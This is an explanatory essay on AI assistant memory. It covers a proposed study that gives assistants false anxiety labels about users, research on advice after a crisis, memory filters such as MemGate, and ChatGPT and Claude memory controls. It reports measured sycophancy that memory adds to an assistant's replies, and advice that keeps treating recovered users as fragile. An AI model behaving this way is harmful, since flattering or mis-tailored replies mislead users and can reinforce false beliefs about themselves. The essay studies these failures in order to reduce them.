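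The last conversation would be with an assistant that had no memory and the same instructions for everyone. This assistant would serve the same purpose as the new opponent in the 1978 noise experiment. If users from the anxious group stopped sounding worried, they had probably been responding to how the first assistant treated them. If they still sounded worried, they might have formed a habit or come to see themselves differently, and a questionnaire afterwards could help show which.

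Questionnaires alone wouldn't be enough to detect the effect. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalized advice, participants moved their rankings closer to the AI's without rating the AI any differently. Users could similarly be satisfied with the assistant, notice nothing unusual about it, and still write more worried messages.

The same data would give an estimate of *k*, the feedback strength in the model described earlier. Suppose the anxious and steady labels correspond to stored scores of 5 and 1, and judges rate the two groups' messages 0.4 points apart on the same scale. Then *k* would be 0.4 divided by 4, or 0.1, and a false label would fade almost as fast as with no feedback.

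### How many people it would need

The number of participants needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups at the usual significance level, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people.

| Difference between two groups (*d*) | People in each group | People in all four groups |
|---|---|---|
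| 0.3 | 175 | 700 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 1,572 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 6,280 |

The DeepMind trial and Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial each lost about one in ten participants. With similar dropout, a study designed to detect a difference of 0.2 should start with about 1,750 people, slightly fewer than Kirk and colleagues recruited. A study would need to be much bigger to detect an effect of about 0.1, the classroom average, or to test whether the label affects unsure people more than confident ones. If half the participants were unsure of themselves, reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 between the effects on the two groups would take about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of 0.2.

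### Protecting the participants

Deliberately telling an assistant something false about a person carries some risk, even if the worst likely result is a few worried messages. Researchers should exclude people who are in crisis or have a current anxiety disorder, and every assistant should respond normally to signs of real distress. These precautions are worth taking even though they would make the results less informative about the most vulnerable users.

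After the final conversation, the researchers would have to tell participants which label they had received, explain that a lottery had chosen it, and delete it. The DeepMind team also told participants which version of the assistant they had used, and let them ask for their data to be removed. The explanation should not come earlier, because people who know about a label may behave differently. One of Day's users preferred not to know how the chatbot worked, fearing he would keep "looking for, like, hooks" in what it wrote. The researchers should also mention the study's main question, because a participant who sounded anxious for two weeks might otherwise conclude that they are an anxious person.

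A company with a memory product could test for the effect without adding false traits to anyone's memory. It could leave all stored entries unchanged but withhold the personality traits from the model for a random half of users. The test would then use traits that the product had actually inferred. Comparing the two groups would show how much the stored traits affect what users write, but it would combine the effects of true and false traits. To separate them, the company would need an independent measure of what each user was like before the assistant stored anything.

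### Why simulated users cannot replace people

Researchers often test assistants on simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person. Simulated users are cheap, and testing on them avoids upsetting real people. On the assistant's side of the loop, they would be useful for checking that the labels reach the model, that the replies differ, and that the memory updates as intended.

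Simulated users can't show how far a real user's behavior would shift. If the instructions describe the simulated Maya as calm, the model may keep her calm whatever the assistant writes. If they leave her temperament open, the model may infer from the assistant's soothing tone that she is supposed to be nervous and write her next message that way. Either way, *k* would describe the simulator and its instructions, and running the test on a million simulated users would only make that value more precise.

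A simulated user also has no life outside the conversation. The real Maya remembers other decisions she has made, can ask a friend about the probation clause, and may be too busy to read the second paragraph. She also formed a view of herself long before she used the assistant. Any of these might stop the assistant's expectation from affecting her, but a simulation would account for them only if the researchers included them and gave each the right weight. To find the right weights, the researchers would need the same measurements from real people that the simulation was supposed to replace.

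## How can an assistant take a user's vulnerability into account without reinforcing it?

An assistant can harm someone by forgetting a real vulnerability, or by acting on a record of one that is false or out of date. Developers can reduce these risks by changing what the assistant stores, when it uses a memory, how it updates it, and what the user can see and correct. Researchers have tested several ways of controlling which memories affect a reply, but they measured the assistant's replies, not whether users became less anxious.

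### Why forgetting can be dangerous

Suppose a man tells an assistant in March that he is having suicidal thoughts, and in June he asks it to help him give away his belongings. An assistant with no memory of March would probably assume he is moving house and suggest a charity that collects furniture. One that remembered would have good reason to ask how he is. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) cites clinical research showing that risk can stay high after a crisis and that support during this period can reduce it.

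Some people with mental health conditions also want an assistant to remember them. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had conditions such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder and used chatbots for support. One found talking to a chatbot superficial compared with seeing a therapist regularly, because a therapist gradually pieces together what is going on. Another, who helps care for his mother, said ChatGPT eased his anxiety by repeatedly reminding him of what he was achieving. A memory can therefore record a user's strengths as well as their difficulties.

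The people interviewed also wanted control. One liked that the chatbot remembered things but added, "I'd want to choose what it keeps". All 20 were current users, so we can't learn from the study what people who had tried a chatbot and given up would have wanted.

### Why remembering can hold someone back

An assistant may go on treating someone as fragile after they have recovered. To study how assistants behave after a crisis, Min and colleagues ran 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each, based on chats donated by 22 people. In two-thirds of the simulations, the simulated user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. Half of these users never mentioned the crisis again, and the other half mentioned it one to three more times.

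Other models then judged whether the assistant's advice suited the user's stage of recovery. Advice counted as premature if the assistant pressed long-term plans on a user still in distress, and as lagging if it offered only immediate calming techniques to a user ready for next steps.

When users brought up a crisis again, 7.4% of the advice they received outside the most acute moments was premature, compared with 2.3% in similar calm stretches of the same conversations. After an anxiety crisis, lagging advice was more common. Among users who never mentioned the crisis again, 41.6% of the advice they received once they were ready to move on was still about calming down.

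The assistant also left out support that clinicians expected. This happened in 82.7% of the anxiety sessions where the user never returned to the crisis, and in 66.8% of those where they did. The most common omissions were following up and helping to plan next steps. An assistant that keeps offering calming exercises but never helps with a plan resembles the accommodating parents described earlier.

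These results come from one assistant model and only 22 people's chats, so the evidence is narrower than the number of simulations suggests. Because the users were simulated, the results also can't show whether better-timed advice would help anyone recover. An assistant that doesn't bring up a past crisis isn't always making a mistake, since a user who never mentions it again may not want to discuss it. Min and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a case for more intervention by default, because a check-in might prevent a relapse but might also be an unwelcome reminder.

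### How sure should the assistant be?

The answer depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the user is still vulnerable, *H* the harm the assistant prevents by acting on the memory if they are, and *C* the harm it causes by acting if they aren't. Acting is better on average when:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that asking a man at risk of suicide how he is prevents 20 times as much harm as the same question causes a man who is fine. The assistant should then ask whenever the chance that he is at risk is above 1/21, or about 5%. If unneeded reassurance hurts a calm user as much as reassurance helps an anxious one, the assistant should reassure a user only when the chance that they are anxious is above 50%. By the earlier estimate, Maya's exam messages made it only about 27% likely that she is generally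 anxious. That is too low to justify reassuring her about a contract, though the same chance that a user was at risk of suicide would easily justify asking how they are.

The calculation assumes that acting on a true memory helps. Reassurance may not help an anxious user in the long run. If it doesn't, *H* is smaller and the threshold is even higher.

### Storing a dated event instead of a trait

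An assistant could record what happened, when it happened and how the user described it, and then delete the record once it no longer matters. It would record Maya's worry as being about one exam, and delete that record before she received the job offer.

Pulipaka and colleagues argue that the most effective protection is to prevent the assistant from storing or reusing inappropriate memories indiscriminately. They tested ways to limit reuse but did not test changing what the assistant stores.

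A system could also require more evidence before it stores anything as lasting. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *PersonaMem-v3* when building user profiles from social media activity. An explicit action such as a "like" counts as one point toward a preference, and an implicit one such as lingering on a post counts as half a point. A lasting preference needs at least 20 points, while a short-term interest needs 3.

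Under this rule, Maya's three messages could count as a short-term concern but would fall far short of a lasting trait. Jiang and colleagues chose these thresholds to create realistic test data, so the rule hasn't been shown to protect anyone. The right thresholds for anxiety could be very different.

Dates may also not be enough. The memory system in Min and colleagues' simulations dated every entry, but the assistant's advice still lagged. The researchers didn't compare it with a system without dates, so the dates may have helped a little.

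The main risk of deleting memories is that the assistant may lose one that matters. A developer can set the memory of an exam worry to expire the day after the exam, but no one can know in advance when a suicidal person will be out of danger. It would be safer to let everyday worries expire automatically and keep a disclosure of serious danger until the user removes it. Storing people's own words also puts their privacy at risk, since a quotation can reveal more than a short label if someone else reads it.

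### Keeping a memory out of replies that don't need it

The simplest way to limit the use of memories is to tell the model when to use them. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several such instructions on five models. Telling a model to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary reduced inappropriate use, but it also suppressed useful personalization. The instructions with the best balance were to sort memories as directly relevant, contextually relevant or irrelevant, and never to treat the user's opinions as fact. An automated process had revised these instructions after examining the models' mistakes.

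Another approach is to filter the memories before the model sees them. Many memory systems turn the request and each memory into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how similar each memory's list is to the request's. A system can then leave out any memory whose similarity falls below a threshold. Alternatively, a second language model can choose which memories to include.

Zhang and colleagues developed a third kind of filter, MemGate, because a memory can resemble a request and still be inappropriate. MemGate is a small neural network that takes the request and the memory together as input. It multiplies each number in the list representing the memory by a value between 0 and 1, then measures the memory's similarity to the request again.

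For example, suppose the request is (0.8, 0.6) and the memory is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a similarity of 0.96. If MemGate multiplies the memory's first number by 0.1, the similarity falls to about 0.66, and a more suitable memory may take its place. In the main version, each list has 384 numbers rather than two. Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 1,640 examples, each pairing a request with one suitable memory and one unsuitable one.

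The table shows how often replies failed before and after each change. The MemGate figures are for GPT-4o-mini in OpenClaw, a personal agent that can use software tools. The teams used different models and setups, so figures are directly comparable only within a row.

| Change | Irrelevant memory affected the reply | Sycophantic reply | Helpful memory not fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold raised from 0 to 60% | 50% → 0% | 88% → 14% | 20% → 97% |
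| Second language model chooses memories | 50% → 31% | Almost no change | 19% → 27% |
| MemGate added | 27.0% → 3.5% | 33.5% → 31.5% | 14.3% → 6.7% |

A strict similarity threshold works mostly by switching memory off, so the assistant also fails to make full use of nearly every helpful memory. MemGate does much better on irrelevant memories and adds little delay, increasing the typical memory search time from 1.47 to 1.59 seconds.

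But MemGate reduces sycophancy only slightly. GPT-4o-mini gave sycophantic answers 25.0% of the time without memory. Memory added 8.5 percentage points, and MemGate removed only 2 of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's own tendency to agree. Another likely reason is that a user's mistaken belief is often about the subject of the question, so a relevance filter lets it through.

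Maya's entry could get through for the same reason. A filter might reasonably classify a note about anxiety as relevant to a big decision, but it can't detect that the note is wrong. MemGate did somewhat better in the earlier test with supposed personality traits such as impatience, where it reduced the rate of unsuitable settings from 62.9% to 54.3%. The rate without memory was 48.6%.

Filters could also miss the danger to the man who is giving away his belongings. His request has little in common with his messages about suicide, so a similarity filter might well leave those messages out when the assistant most needs them. A system that filters ordinary memories would need a separate check for serious danger.

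Developers should therefore measure whether an assistant leaves out memories when appropriate, as well as whether it recalls them. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures for its latest system. Factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. An assistant could score well on both measures and still reassure users who are already calm.

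### Asking open questions without withholding advice

Maya's assistant could ask how she feels about the offer instead of what worries her. The evidence that this would change her answer comes from the earlier interview experiments, in which people asked the questions. Neither Pulipaka and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared different kinds of questions asked by an assistant.

Open questions make it easier to hide a problem, since a person who is struggling can answer "fine". Some people want more direct questions. One of Purohit and Heuer's participants complained that ChatGPT had never given him a mental health questionnaire, so it went in "kind of blind". A questionnaire the user asked for is less likely to mislead the assistant than a leading question in a contract review, because the user knows what it is for.

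An assistant can also ask questions instead of helping. In Min and colleagues' simulations, the assistant gave advice in 65.4% of its turns with users who wrote in an upset tone, compared with 69.4% to 72.8% for users with other tones. It gave the upset users more questions and affirmations instead. The advice they did receive suited their stage of recovery slightly better, so giving less of it wasn't necessarily wrong. But asking Maya about her feelings would help her less than telling her that she can negotiate her salary, so the assistant should give that advice first and then ask.

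### Correcting for the assistant's own influence

When the assistant updates its memory, it could save its own question along with the user's answer. Instead of "User is worried about the probation clause," it would write "When asked what worried her most, user named the probation clause." Any person or model reading the second version could see that the assistant had prompted the worry. As calculated earlier, a worried answer to such a question is weak evidence that the person is anxious.

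A system that stores traits as scores could subtract its estimated influence from each new score. In the earlier feedback model, the assistant's treatment shifts the score of Maya's reply by *k*(*s* − *b*), where *k* is the feedback strength, *s* is her stored score and *b* is the average. If the developer estimates *k* as *c*, the system can subtract *c*(*s* − *b*) from the score of each reply before storing it. This reduces the feedback strength to *k* − *c*.

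If *k* is 0.5 and the developer estimates it correctly, half of a false label disappears after about 7 updates instead of 14. If the developer instead estimates *k* at 0.8, the system subtracts too much. A real difference from the average then settles at 1/1.3, or about 77%, of its true size, so the system underestimates the anxiety of people who really are anxious. Without a measured value of *k*, there is no good way yet to choose *c*.

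The assistant should also save episodes that contradict a stored trait, such as Maya calmly reviewing a contract. This requires storing more about her, including many uneventful conversations. Calm messages can also be misleading, because people in distress sometimes insist that they are well.

The case for these changes is based on arithmetic and research with people, and the experiments on filters provide no evidence about them. The changes should apply only to what the assistant concludes about a user's character. Some people mention a serious problem only when asked, so the assistant should respond fully to what they say even when its question was leading.

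### Showing users what the assistant has inferred

Maya knows better than the assistant whether she is usually anxious, so letting her see and correct the entry could remove the error at its source. In the earlier experiments, people who knew about an expectation were better able to resist it.

But showing her the entry could lead her to adopt it, as people adopted the labels that targeted ads implied. The users most at risk of this may be the least likely to correct a false label. Someone who is sure she is calm would probably delete "needs reassurance" at once, while someone unsure of herself might assume the assistant had noticed something. A person who already thinks of herself as fragile might be glad to keep it. Purohit and Heuer similarly describe users' sense of control over a chatbot as partly an illusion, because people in distress don't always steer a conversation in a helpful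 direction.

The assistant could show Maya the evidence without the label, such as "You were worried the night before your exam in May." She can agree with that sentence without accepting anything about her character. This is better than hiding the entry, which would leave her unable to correct a mistake that was already affecting the assistant's replies to her. The assistant could also ask how she would like it to respond, for example whether she prefers short or detailed answers, instead of asking her to confirm that she is anxious.

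None of the labeling experiments described earlier gave people a memory entry they could edit, so we can't infer from them how many users would delete a false label, how many would adopt it, or whether showing users the evidence instead of the label would help.

### What ChatGPT and Claude users can control

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, while details it draws from past chats can change over time. Deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories saved from it, so if Maya deleted the conversation about her exam, the line about her anxiety could remain. Turning off saved memories doesn't erase them either.

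Users can also stop ChatGPT from referring to past chats. OpenAI then schedules what ChatGPT remembered from those chats for deletion within 30 days, but leaves the chats in the user's history. The company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

AI Toolbox (2026), a software vendor's guide, describes further controls. Users can correct ChatGPT's summary of what it remembers, or mark something with "Don't mention this again". If that mark only stopped ChatGPT from mentioning Maya's nerves, its replies could still be overly gentle. Temporary chats never add to memory, but they can still use existing memories unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before the first message.

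Claude users can pause memory, which keeps existing entries but stops Claude from using them or adding more. According to Anthropic, they can also turn memory off for a single chat or reset it, which permanently deletes all entries. In August 2026, Anthropic extended the same memory to Cowork, where Claude carries out office tasks. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) reports that users can't control memory separately in chat and Cowork. A note from the night before Maya's exam could therefore affect an email Claude later drafts to her employer.

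Whether Maya could see an inferred trait depends on how the product stored it. Claude would list the trait among her saved topics if it had saved it as one. But even if the list were empty, Claude could still find the exam messages by searching her past conversations when she asked it to. ChatGPT's summary may be incomplete, so a trait missing from it might still be stored. If Maya did see an entry for the trait, she still couldn't tell from it how the trait had changed the replies she received.

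### Maya's entry and reply, rewritten

Under these measures, the assistant would replace "User is anxious and needs reassurance" with something like this:

> May 14, the night before an exam. User wrote, "I've forgotten everything." Delete after the exam unless she asks to keep it.

The entry would be gone by the time Maya pasted in her job offer a few weeks later. Even if the assistant had failed to delete it, the date and the exam would show that it had nothing to do with the offer. The assistant could reply:

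> The offer looks sound. The letter describes the salary as a proposal, so you could ask for a little more before you accept. The probation clause is standard and lets either side end the job with a week's notice during the first three months. How does the offer compare with what you were hoping for?

This is almost the same reply that Maya would have received without any memory, except that it ends with an open question. If she answered that she was happy with the job but wanted more money, the assistant could save:

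> On June 9, the assistant asked the user how a job offer compared with her hopes. She wrote, "Good, but I'd like more money." This note should be deleted once she has replied to the employer.

If Maya wrote instead that she hadn't slept since the offer arrived, the assistant should respond to that. It wouldn't need a stored trait to notice her worry, because she had described it without being asked a leading question. If she often had trouble sleeping before decisions, the assistant could ask whether she wanted it to remember this and what help would be useful. She might ask for a checklist or a reminder of decisions she had handled well. The assistant could then save her request instead of its own judgment of her.
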